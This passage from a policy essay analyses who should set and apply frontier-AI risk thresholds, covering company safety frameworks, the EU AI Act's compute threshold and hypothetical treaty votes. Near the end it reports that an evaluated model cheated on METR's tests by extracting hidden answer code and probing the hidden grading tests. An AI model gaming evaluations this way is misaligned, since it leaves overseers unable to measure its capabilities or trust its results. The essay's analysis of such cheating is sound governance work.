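This resembles the NAFTA interpretation of 2001, except that Canada needed two other governments to agree to its reading and still had to persuade three arbitrators to apply it. Anthropic chose its reading and applied it without needing anyone else's agreement. That reading may well have been right, since a threshold that many existing models cross does little to pick out the dangerous ones. Anthropic also disclosed the problem when it could have kept quiet. The objection is to the order of events. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the usual sequence in risk management, in which an organisation sets its criteria while planning and later judges the risks against those "pre-established criteria". Anthropic could have treated Opus 4.7 as over the line under the old wording and applied a better one to later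 models.

### Thresholds that outsiders cannot compare

Because companies use different thresholds and tests, a lenient ruling is harder to notice. Anterola and colleagues compared the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. On hacking, OpenAI's thresholds depend on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on whether the model gives attackers enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". A model could therefore reach OpenAI's High level without triggering Google DeepMind's threshold, even if both companies applied their policies correctly.

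The companies also rely heavily on private tests. An outsider checking a finding may not have the test questions, the software that runs them or the version of the model the company used. Anterola and colleagues argue that this encourages a race to the bottom, because a company can relax its safeguards while claiming to meet much the same commitments as its competitors, who then face pressure to relax theirs too.

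They propose common minimum thresholds, which any company could exceed. The lowest threshold for hacking would be the ability to complete the 32-step attack at all. Every company would use the same testing software and let the model process up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. Models do better when they can process more tokens, with gains of up to 59 per cent between 10 million and 100 million, so a company that chose the lower limit could get a reassuring result without cheating.

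They also want testers to fix the number of attempts in advance. To keep a single lucky attempt from deciding the matter, they would trigger the threshold only if the lower end of a confidence interval is above zero. But with the method they chose, the lower end is above zero whenever the model succeeds even once, so a single lucky attempt can still trigger the threshold. The result therefore depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model with a 5 per cent chance of success on each independent attempt has about a 40 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 92 per cent chance in fifty. Choosing ten or fifty sets a general rule for all models, but someone who already had a rough idea of a model's success rate could choose the number with that model's result in mind.

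Their proposal depends less on the company's honesty, since others could repeat the test. They acknowledge that the financial estimates behind it rest partly on their own assumptions, which even people with no stake in Astra or Mythos Preview have to make.

### The case for letting companies set thresholds

Companies know the most about their models. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) lists the main tasks of AI safety, such as making models resist manipulation and monitoring their use, and argues that only the developer could take primary responsibility for them. This is a good reason to make companies do the work and to ask their advice about thresholds. It is a weaker reason to let them decide how much risk other people should bear, because a company can know how likely its model is to help an attacker without knowing what likelihood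 is acceptable.

The companies can also move quickly. Ball doubts that a traditional regulator could keep up. He points out that lawmakers had written thresholds based on a model's characteristics before developers began using large amounts of extra training to teach models to reason. Many of those thresholds would have missed the new models, which were plainly among the most advanced. Anthropic, by contrast, issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, ending with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a pace no treaty body could match. But the same speed let the company revise a threshold the month after it proved awkward, and outsiders have little to hold the company to when its rules change so often.

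The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief from the industry's own association, recommends setting thresholds before development begins. If companies followed this strictly, they would choose a threshold before seeing a score, which would remove much of the temptation to fit the threshold to the result. They could still correct a bad threshold for later models, as with Kaufmann-Kohler's cut-off date.

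The remaining argument for companies setting their own thresholds is that nobody else is setting them. At the Seoul summit, 27 countries and the European Union said they would develop shared thresholds for severe risks, which they meant to have ready for the next summit, in France in early 2025. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, saw this as a sign that governments were willing to challenge the limits companies had set for themselves. In July 2026 Anterola and colleagues still found no instrument that could enforce a common minimum across companies.

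This resembles the legal rule of necessity, which lets a judge with an interest in a case hear it when no disinterested judge can, except that no court is involved. If no disinterested body can set a threshold, a company that sets its own is doing better than one that sets none. But that excuse holds only while there is no alternative, and companies can help or hinder the creation of one. Anthropic's reason for dropping its pause commitment is also an argument for someone to choose a threshold for all developers, because if the danger depends on what every developer does, no single developer can choose the right threshold for itself.

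Experts mostly want companies to share the job of setting thresholds. In autumn 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asked 166 people from government, business, universities and civil society to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The statement that companies alone should set thresholds scored lowest, at −1.43. Letting companies do it alone for now and governments later scored −1.03, and governments alone scored −0.42. Respondents preferred panels that included companies, governments, researchers and affected people (1.08). The statement that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set had the second-highest score (1.54).

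The respondents were more relaxed about who checks compliance. They preferred accredited third parties (1.28), but also mildly agreed that AI companies themselves should verify whether a system had crossed a threshold (0.79). This looks like the reverse of the maxim's traditional scope, which restricts deciding cases more than making rules. Part of the difference comes from the wording, because the questions about setting thresholds asked whether companies should do it "solely", while a respondent could want both a company and an outsider to check a model. Still, the ratings suggest that people mind self-interest a good deal in making rules as well as in applying them, at least when the rule sets how much danger a company may impose on everyone else.

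### What has moved outside the companies

Reforms have mostly affected the stages after the thresholds are set. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview independently, so the public did not have to rely on Anthropic's account of the model's abilities. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) covers external review of the company's risk reports, including how to select reviewers. A good reviewer could expose a badly reasoned finding, but Anthropic still writes the thresholds, as its May revision showed.

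California's SB 53 adds legal penalties and defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to causing more than a billion dollars of damage. But Anterola and colleagues point out that the law penalises a developer only for failing to follow its own framework. This resembles Coke's remedy for the College of Physicians, except that the College's rule bound other doctors, so its members had no reason to make it too weak. An AI company does have a reason, because the state will enforce the rule against the company that wrote it. Precise commitments make breaches easier to detect, and a company that sets no threshold for hacking cannot violate one.

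Ball would go further and let the government authorise private bodies to certify developers. A developer that opted in would have to meet a higher standard of care, and in return would be protected from some lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. The certifiers would compete on cost, on how they checked compliance and on their technical standards. Bodies outside the company would then set some of the rules as well as judge compliance. But developers could choose their certifier, which would give certifiers a reason not to be too strict. Ball includes safeguards against such a race to the bottom and has the government oversee the certifiers, so the plan would depend on how independent the government was of the developers.

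## The EU AI Act: a legislated threshold and decisions about single models

Ball's certifiers are only a proposal, but the European Union already has a law that sets one threshold instead of leaving it to developers. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, passed the AI Act in 2024. Article 51 sets a threshold for all models, and Article 52 provides for decisions about particular ones. The European Commission, the EU's executive, makes those decisions and can change the threshold.

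### The number in Article 51

The Act's strictest duties for model developers, which it calls providers, apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". These are models that can do many tasks and are advanced enough to cause harm on a large scale. Their providers must test them for weaknesses, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from hackers.

Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities". The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can also decide to put an individual model in the class.

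The presumption is a rule under both tests that lawyers draw from the Denver tax cases. It covers every present and future developer, and it depends on the general fact that more computation tends to produce more capable models. But the legislators knew which developers it would cover first. When negotiators agreed on the figure in December 2023, the Commission explained that it covered OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google DeepMind's Gemini. Both companies were American, and as far as anyone knew, no European developer had crossed the threshold.

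In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper opposing binding rules for general-purpose models and proposing codes of conduct instead. Mistral, a French developer, and Aleph Alpha, a German one, had lobbied against strict rules. Mistral had help from its adviser Cédric O, a former French digital minister. OpenAI had lobbied EU officials in 2022 against treating general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. Most of this lobbying was about whether developers should have binding duties, and there is little public evidence that anyone pressed for 10²⁵ in particular. But a threshold that no known European model reached was a convenient compromise for governments that had opposed having one.

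Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary "to reflect the state of the art", for instance when algorithms or hardware improve. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a regulation it makes under a power granted by the legislature. Under Article 97 it must first consult experts from the member states. Parliament or the Council can then block the act within three months, or six if either asks for more time, and either can revoke the power. The Commission may also add benchmarks and other indicators. This fits the advice in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and recommends that lawmakers be able to replace the metric as well as the number. In July 2026 the threshold was still 10²⁵.

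Developers can lobby over a delegated act, but they have no right to a hearing on it. In *Atlanta* (1999), a dispute about banana imports, the EU's Court of Justice held that the right to be heard in proceedings against a particular person does not extend to lawmaking. A delegated act is not formally legislation, but it is just as general, so the same reasoning probably applies. Parliament can also veto a delegated act, which gives Europeans some of the remote political power that Holmes relied on in the Denver case. MacKinnon found less of that power at the FTC.

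### Decisions about one model

*Article 52*, from the same European Commission edition, sets out the procedure for single models. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition or of learning that it will. With the notification, the provider may argue that, because of its specific characteristics, the model "exceptionally" does not present systemic risks. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, it rejects them and the model stays in the class.

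The Commission can also designate a model that the provider has not reported to it, or one below the threshold. It may act on its own initiative or after a qualified alert under *Article 90* from the scientific panel, a body of outside experts. The criteria for designation in *Annex XIII* include the model's size, its benchmark scores and how many businesses use it.

These decisions are adjudication, because they apply a standard to one model on facts about that model. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives people rights in such decisions that it does not give them in the making of a delegated act. Article 41 entitles people to have EU institutions handle their affairs "impartially, fairly and within a reasonable time", to be heard before any individual measure that would harm them, to see their file and to receive reasons. The word "individual" draws much the same distinction as Holmes's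 phrase about people affected "upon individual grounds".

Article 52 gives a provider whose model crosses the compute threshold one opportunity to argue against its classification as a systemic-risk model, and sets no deadline for the Commission's answer. If the arguments fail, the provider has no express right to ask for a reassessment, whereas a provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for one after six months if it has new reasons.

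The Commission can also amend the criteria in Annex XIII by delegated act. If it found that a model it wanted to designate did not quite meet the criteria, it could change them and then designate the model. Parliament or the Council could block the change, but they would be voting on a general list of criteria and might not know which model had prompted the change.

### A model at twice the threshold

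Suppose a developer plans a model called Plover with 200 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and 16.7 trillion tokens of training text. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per parameter per token:

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.67 × 10¹³) ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

If the training runs at a steady rate for 100 days, Plover will pass 10²⁵ on about day 50. But the two weeks begin much earlier, when the developer knows the model will cross the threshold. The Act's drafters intended this. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* reproduces the Act's explanation that training takes "considerable planning", including the allocation of computing power in advance.

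Because the arguments go in with the notification, the developer may have to explain why Plover is harmless before the model exists and can be tested. It could point to smaller trial runs. If most of the training text is repetitive transcripts in forty minor languages, for example, those runs might suggest that Plover will be no more capable than an ordinary model trained with a quarter of the computation, or 5 × 10²⁴, which is well below the threshold.

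Plover's developer claims that the model is not very capable, but it is not entirely clear that Article 52 allows this kind of argument. Its wording seems to describe a model that is highly capable but for some reason not dangerous. According to two law firms, the Commission takes a broader view in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* explains that a provider may contest a model's classification by showing that it lacks high-impact capabilities. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) adds that the burden of proof is on the provider, and that the Commission will consider how far the computation exceeds the threshold and anything else that affects "achieved or expected capabilities". Plover is at twice the threshold, so its developer would have more to explain than the developer of a model at 1.1 times the threshold.

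Deciding Plover's status requires facts about its data and trial runs, which the developer knows best. The Commission must also decide how weak a model must be, relative to its computation, to count as an exception, and developers will read that answer as a rule for later cases. Article 51 classifies a model as soon as it meets the condition, and Article 52 does not suspend Plover's duties while the Commission decides, so the safe course would be to comply in the meantime.

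If the Commission rejects the arguments, the developer can sue. Recital 169 of the Act, reprinted as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*, makes all the Commission's decisions under the Act reviewable by the EU's courts. The judges could annul a rejection that rested on a legal or procedural mistake or a clear error of assessment, but would not normally decide for themselves how dangerous Plover was. If the Commission accepts the arguments, hardly anyone can object. Article 52 gives no hearing to rival developers or to people whom Plover might harm, and outsiders find it hard to get standing to challenge a decision addressed to somebody else. The public therefore has less protection against a Commission that is too lenient than the developer has against one that is too strict.

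### Raising the threshold during the case

While Plover's case is pending, the Commission raises the threshold to 3 × 10²⁵. Article 51 has no rule for pending cases. EU courts usually judge a decision by the law in force when the institution made it, so a decision made after the change would presumably apply the new figure. Plover, at two-thirds of the new threshold, would then no longer need an exception.

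The new figure would shift the burden of proof to the Commission without proving that Plover was safe. Previously, the developer had to show that Plover was an exception. The Commission could still try to place Plover in the class, but it would have to show that the model had high-impact capabilities, which qualify a model regardless of how much computation was used to train it.

This looks like the NAFTA interpretation of 2001, but Canada was the defendant in that case, and the Commission has no financial stake in Plover. Parliament or the Council could also stop the change, which no one could do in 2001. The Commission would have to show that the new figure reflected the state of the art, and a court could check that.

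The other models near the threshold matter a great deal. If thirty models had crossed 10²⁵ and half of them were years behind the most advanced, the Commission would have a good general reason to raise the threshold. If Plover were the only model between the old threshold and the new one, and its home government had asked for the change, the delegated act would amount to a ruling in Plover's favour, made without examining the model. The Commission would probably have been drafting the new threshold while it read the developer's arguments, since the objection period alone takes months.

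Kaufmann-Kohler's cut-off for pending cases would be less useful here than under NAFTA, because it would keep Plover under strict duties that the Commission no longer thought necessary for models of its size. If the new threshold is too lenient, it is too lenient for every developer, and the remedy is for Parliament to block it. A cut-off makes more sense when the Commission lowers the threshold. If the Commission failed to justify designating a model at 8 × 10²⁴ and then cut the threshold to 5 × 10²⁴, it would be changing the rule to win a case it was losing.

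A delegated act that raises the threshold should contain a transitional clause. New rules do not normally change past duties, so the Commission might still fine Plover's developer for neglecting its duties in the months before the increase. The developer would argue that the milder rule should apply. It would be better to settle this before anyone knows which companies it will affect.

### The thresholds that providers still write

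Crossing the 10²⁵ threshold gives a company extra duties but does not stop it from releasing its model. Companies write a second set of thresholds, which determine how much risk is too much. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires signatories to define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. The company then decides which tiers are acceptable, runs evaluations, and proceeds only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable.

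This is much the same arrangement as in OpenAI's and Anthropic's own frameworks, except that signatories send their frameworks and a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Code is voluntary, but assessing and reducing systemic risks is a legal duty, so the AI Office can reject a tier that makes a dangerous model look acceptable.

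Companies also had a part in writing the Code. Independent experts drafted it after consulting many interested groups, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). In 2025, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that the model providers had their own workshops with the drafters, while other participants had far less access.

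The first draft of the code of practice required signatories to ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for example by the AI Office and outside evaluators, as The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* reported. The final text still requires independent external evaluators, with two exceptions described in the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A company need not use them if it can demonstrate that its model is "similarly safe" to another model that has already been shown to comply, or if it cannot appoint a qualified evaluator.

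To use the "similarly safe" exception, a company compares the two models itself, partly by their benchmark scores. It makes the first decision about whether anyone else needs to check its work, much as a permanent member of the Security Council decides whether it is a party to a dispute. The AI Office can disagree, but it would be starting from the company's evidence. The exception saves money when a developer releases a slightly altered version of a tested model. It is riskier when a new model gets similar scores because the benchmark is too easy to show the difference between them.

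The other exception is a version of the rule of necessity. Few people can test whether a frontier model can help with biological weapons, and a company should not have to wait indefinitely for one of them. But the company decides how much to pay evaluators, how long to give them and what access to allow, so it can help create the shortage that excuses it. The drafters could have reduced this problem by having the AI Office supply an evaluator whenever a company failed to find one.

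The Code also has companies divide responsibility for risk internally. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal study of this part, lists four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring those who manage it, and providing assurance that the system works. Separating these roles should make it harder for the manager who wants to launch a model to also approve the tests, but everyone involved still works for the company that will profit from the launch.

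### The Commission as rule-maker, investigator and source of fines

The Commission combines more functions than the FTC did in the charm school case. It can amend the threshold for all models, classify one model, investigate its developer and impose a fine. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) describes a hybrid system in which the Commission shares enforcement with the member states, but the Commission holds nearly all the power over general-purpose models.

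*Article 92*, in the European Commission's edition, lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself when the provider's information is insufficient or when the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk. The Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission may appoint independent experts to run the tests and may demand access to the model, including its source code. Under *Article 101* of the same edition, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million.

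Fines do not make the Commission a party to its own cases, as they did the censors in Bonham's case, because the money normally goes into the EU's general budget and no official's salary depends on it. A more serious conflict is that the Commission also promotes European AI. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes a meeting in November 2026 at which the AI Office reported on both its enforcement and its innovation work. An American developer facing a large fine might suspect that the Commission wanted to help European competitors, and a European developer asking for an exception might hope to benefit from the same preference.

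The procedural safeguards are mostly in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which the Commission adopted in July 2026 with the approval of a committee of member states. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The provider can see the documents mentioned in the findings, and its outside lawyers and technical experts can usually see the whole file unredacted. The reply must be in writing and no longer than 50 pages. An American court applying *Londoner* might have expected the provider to have some chance to argue in person.

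In an emergency, the Commission can order a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, based on a provisional finding that the provider broke the law. The regulation does not set out a hearing for this. It also does not cover decisions under Article 52, so Plover's developer would have to rely on the Charter for anything beyond its one set of arguments. This gap is odd because being in the class may cost a small developer more than a modest fine.

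The rules on outside experts mainly address conflicts of interest. Members of the scientific panel must be independent of every AI provider. When the Commission appoints an expert to test a model, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contracts with AI providers in at least the previous 12 months. It must also consider the expert's work for the Commission on earlier evaluations, which guards a little against experts who depend on the regulator for their income. None of these factors automatically excludes an expert. Each expert also declares their interests. A developer can object to an expert, but the regulation provides for removal in response only if the objection proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert does not qualify.

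The regulation covers prejudgment less thoroughly. The scientific panel can alert the Commission to a dangerous model, and the Commission can then appoint a panel member to test it. Nothing in the regulation expressly stops the Commission from choosing someone who voted for the alert. The test result may settle the case, even though the tester is not a judge, so the Commission would do better to choose someone else.

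The Court of Justice is the main outside check. It has unlimited jurisdiction over fines, so it can cancel, reduce or increase them without deferring to the Commission on the amount. In *Schindler* (2013), a lift manufacturers' cartel case, the Court held that the Commission could impose competition fines without violating the right to an independent tribunal, because judges could fully review them. The same argument should cover fines under the AI Act. The argument is weaker for classification decisions, which the Court reviews more narrowly, and it doesn't help the public when the Commission decides not to act.

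### The first months of enforcement

When the European Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, it had already spent a year talking privately with developers about compliance. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, a page of questions and answers, the Commission called these talks its "first tool of choice" and promised to continue them.

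The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Mondaq article describes two sets of requests. One covered safety, security and independent external evaluations, and reportedly went to developers of some of the most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined the private talks. The AI Office also set up channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser.

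By October the Commission was reviewing the replies. Arab 48 reported that the scientific panel had 60 experts. In November, according to Uuk, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, including how the companies had changed their practices in response. These requests are investigative, and none is a finding that a company broke the law.

The Commission was under pressure from both sides. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, Soares (2026) reports that researchers and campaigners urged it to use its powers early. President Trump had accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced a fine of €890 million against Google under a different law. Soares also notes that Meta had not signed the Code and that X had signed only the safety chapter. A Commission that feared American retaliation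 might be too lenient with American developers, although the developers would complain of bias against them.

Private talks can also lead officials to prejudge a case. If the AI Office spends a year helping a company improve its tests, it may struggle to rule later that the tests were inadequate, since it would be criticising its own advice. Tamm feared that officials would become attached to positions they took in public, and the same can happen with positions they take in private. The talks are probably still worth having, because the companies know so much more than the regulator. But the officials who conduct them should not later decide whether the company complied.

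An open letter to EU leaders in November, which Uuk summarises, pointed to the more basic weakness that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers report about themselves. The signatories wanted the EU to be able to verify claims about computation and test results. Plover's case began only because its developer reported 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If it had reported 9 × 10²⁴, there would have been no notification or decision unless the Commission or the scientific panel had discovered the discrepancy.

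## An international AI regime, stage by stage

The European Union could write a threshold into law because it already had a legislature, an executive and a court. No worldwide body can set a binding limit on AI models, test a model against its developer's wishes or rule that a country has broken its promises about AI. Applying the maxim to such a body therefore means working from proposals, two of which are detailed enough to show who would do each job.

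### Who does what in two proposals

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) modelled on the UN agencies for aviation and shipping. The IAIO would certify countries rather than companies. To be certified, a country would have to adopt the IAIO's standards and show that it could enforce them. If a country was not certified, other members would refuse to import goods it had made with the help of AI, and might also stop selling it advanced chips.

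Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) go much further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, and want nobody to build AI far more capable than people until there is good reason to think it safe. Their draft treaty would forbid new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a threshold that 50 to 100 models had already passed by mid-2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need permission. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the treaty with the help of a technical body.

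| Task | IAIO proposal | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the threshold | The IAIO, working with companies and national regulators | The treaty itself; the technical body may change it, but either power can veto the change |
| Testing | The developer or a third party, under a national regulator | The technical body; American and Chinese inspectors must also approve each run above 10²² FLOP |
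| Ruling on compliance | The IAIO rules on countries; each country rules on its own companies | The United States and China, by consensus |
| Consequences | Other countries close their markets | Extra monitoring, surrender of chips, sanctions or, as a last resort, force |

The IAIO would leave each country to judge its own companies, mainly so that foreign inspectors would not learn the secrets of leading developers. Trager and colleagues cite Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who remarked that people might trust a lift less if a sign said the building's owner had inspected it. A country could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies instead, but Trager and colleagues expect this to help mostly countries that cannot afford their own regulator, so the United States and China would probably continue to judge their own companies.

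The IAIO's board would have seats for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, much as the IAEA's does for nuclear technology, along with seats for other countries, technical experts and civil society. Trager and colleagues leave the voting rules open, so a leading state might vote on its own certificate. Aviation has a partial safeguard: the UN aviation agency audits each country's safety oversight and publishes the result, but the American regulator also makes its own assessment and can keep a country's airlines out. Similarly, a country that thought an IAIO certificate too lenient could still refuse the imports. This would protect large markets better than small ones, which would struggle to do without the leading AI products.

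In the draft treaty, the United States and China could each veto nearly everything. The articles on Council decisions, inspections and disputes do not require an accused member to recuse itself, so either power could block a finding against itself. It could also block an inspection of its own data centres, although the procedure is modelled on a chemical weapons rule that prevents this. Other members could recommend amendments but not vote on them.

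A member that failed to get a finding could still act alone, because the draft treaty lets any member with credible evidence of a violation take "Protective Actions", which may include sabotage and military strikes. The Council would review the action afterwards, but if one of the two powers had taken it, that power could veto the review's conclusion. The threat of such action gives both powers a reason to be honest, much as retaliation does for Vermeule's tennis players, but a wrong call would do far more harm here than in tennis.

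The two vetoes would also affect the threshold. In an emergency the head of the technical body could tighten it at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both powers approved it. Scher and colleagues see the need for consensus as protection against pressure to loosen the limits. It also makes the limits equally hard to tighten, and a limit that stays the same can become looser in practice. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²⁴ FLOP in two years, and the treaty would then allow it. The treaty bans the research behind such gains, though Scher and colleagues accept that some progress might continue anyway. A power whose researchers were ahead could veto a tighter limit and wait until more capable models fell within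 the existing one.

### What the official bodies may do

Governments have not given any of these powers to the existing official bodies. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 members serve as individuals and summarise research without prescribing policy. They must disclose conflicts of interest, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Despite these rules, the United States voted against the list of members in February 2026. The Dialogue lets governments discuss AI governance but cannot bind them. The Assembly scheduled its first meeting for Geneva in July 2026.

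Since 2024, national AI institutes have tested models together through an international network that includes the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU, but not China. The network compares methods but doesn't certify anyone. Axios reported that the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on advanced AI. Any rule that comes out of the dialogue would need both governments' agreement, which is also how the draft treaty's Council makes decisions.

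The UN panel comes closest to a neutral source of the general facts needed to set a threshold. Its limit on how many experts can share a nationality would stop the two countries that host most of the developers from also supplying most of the experts.

### A line that covers eight models or one

Setting a threshold is quasi-legislative by the usual tests. It also involves deciding how much risk is acceptable, and the governments that vote on it represent people who use AI and people whom AI might harm, as well as developers. If the United States and China had to abstain because they host most frontier developers, the remaining countries would set a limit that they could not enforce against either.

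However, two governments that host nearly all the developers would come close to writing rules for themselves if they set the thresholds. They would know which companies each threshold would cover, and people in other countries would have no say. New companies can still become developers, whereas the class of nuclear-weapon states has been closed since 1967, but so few companies can afford to do so that the difference may not matter much for a threshold that lasts a year or two.

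Secrecy would make this worse. Trager and colleagues suggest that a state could recommend a standard to the IAIO without explaining the technical reasons for it. Their example is an advance that makes training ten times as efficient, which the state would want to hide from rivals. Such an advance would be an excellent reason to lower a compute threshold tenfold. But other members could not tell a real discovery from an attempt to catch a competitor with the lower threshold, so a fact they cannot examine is a weak basis for a rule that applies to all of them. Trager and colleagues concede that unexplained advice may persuade fewer people.

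A hypothetical vote on a training-compute threshold shows how choosing a number can become a decision about one company. Any model above the threshold must pass an expensive safety review before its release. Eight models have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP in training: four from State A, three from State B and one from State C. The largest, State A's Osprey, used 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The next two, one from State A and one from State B, used 4 × 10²⁶ and 3 × 10²⁶, and the other five used between 1.1 × 10²⁶ and 2 × 10²⁶.

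A threshold of 10²⁶ covers all eight models, so every state has something to lose. A threshold anywhere between Osprey and the next largest model, such as 5 × 10²⁶ or 10²⁷, covers only Osprey, so a technical debate about where in that range to set it would make no difference to any existing developer.

The three states vote on raising the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷. The change would exempt from review all the models made by companies in States B and C, and three of the four made in State A. Osprey, the fourth, would be the only model in the world that still needs a review. B and C outvote A, two to one. The adopted text doesn't name any company or model, but everyone at the meeting knows they are voting on Osprey.

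A duty to abstain would not help. If a state must abstain only when the proposed line would cover one of its models, State A is disqualified and the two states with companies competing against Osprey decide alone. If it must abstain whenever the proposal would change the position of one of its companies, all three states are disqualified and nobody is left to vote.

How long the line will last matters more. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that training computation for frontier models has grown four- to fivefold a year. If each developer's newest model used four times as much computation every year, three of the eight developers would have models above 10²⁷ after one year, and all eight would after two. A line that the states could not move for ten years would therefore be fairly general, whoever it targeted at first. If they could revise it every six months, they could keep adjusting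 it to current models, and each vote would be about particular companies.

### Measuring a model that cheats

A threshold defined by capability needs a test, and the test procedure can matter as much as where the threshold is set. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran into this problem when it tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes people. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

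Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. It also put code into intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests METR would use to mark its work.

METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure. On that basis, Sol's time horizon was 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting the same attempts as successes raised the estimate above 270 hours. Discarding them gave an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, and left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

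If a treaty banned the release of models with a time horizon above 50 hours, Sol would be under the limit if cheating counted as failure and over it by either of the other methods. Anyone who chose the method after seeing the figures would in effect be deciding whether Sol could be released.

METR was applying its standard method, so there is no reason to think it chose the method to get a particular result. But a method designed for one purpose may suit another badly. When companies want high scores, it makes sense to give no credit for cheating. In a test for danger, a high score counts against the developer, so treating cheating as failure makes the model look safer. A model that breaks into the test to find the answers may be showing the skill that the threshold was meant to catch. The states that set the threshold should therefore decide before the test how to count cheating, based on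 what the threshold is for.

Evaluation involves several kinds of work. Running the tasks and recording what the model did is fact-finding. Deciding whether cheating counts is closer to making a rule. METR also gave an opinion, as an expert witness would. It concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other models and did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI.

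Courts tolerate an expert witness hired by one side because the other side can cross-examine the witness and the judge can disbelieve the evidence. Courts and tribunals expect more impartiality from experts they choose themselves. In 2008 the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, which heard appeals in trade disputes, criticised a panel considering a European ban on hormone-treated beef. The panel had consulted two scientists who had helped to write the international risk assessments that Europe was challenging. The Appellate Body held that this was unfair to Europe on grounds of prejudgment rather than financial interest, since the scientists were in effect assessing criticism of their own work.

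How neutral the evaluators need to be therefore depends on whether a separate body can question them, order a second test and reject their conclusions. If one can, a government's own institute can safely be one of the witnesses. Otherwise, the institute's score will decide the case, so the institute should be as neutral as a judge.

METR was less free to speak than an ordinary witness. It tested Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its account before publication. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential information, and it reports that their review changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A company with that right can suppress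 a result without having to influence the test. METR had published its evaluation of an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, under the same approval requirement.

### Independence for the testers

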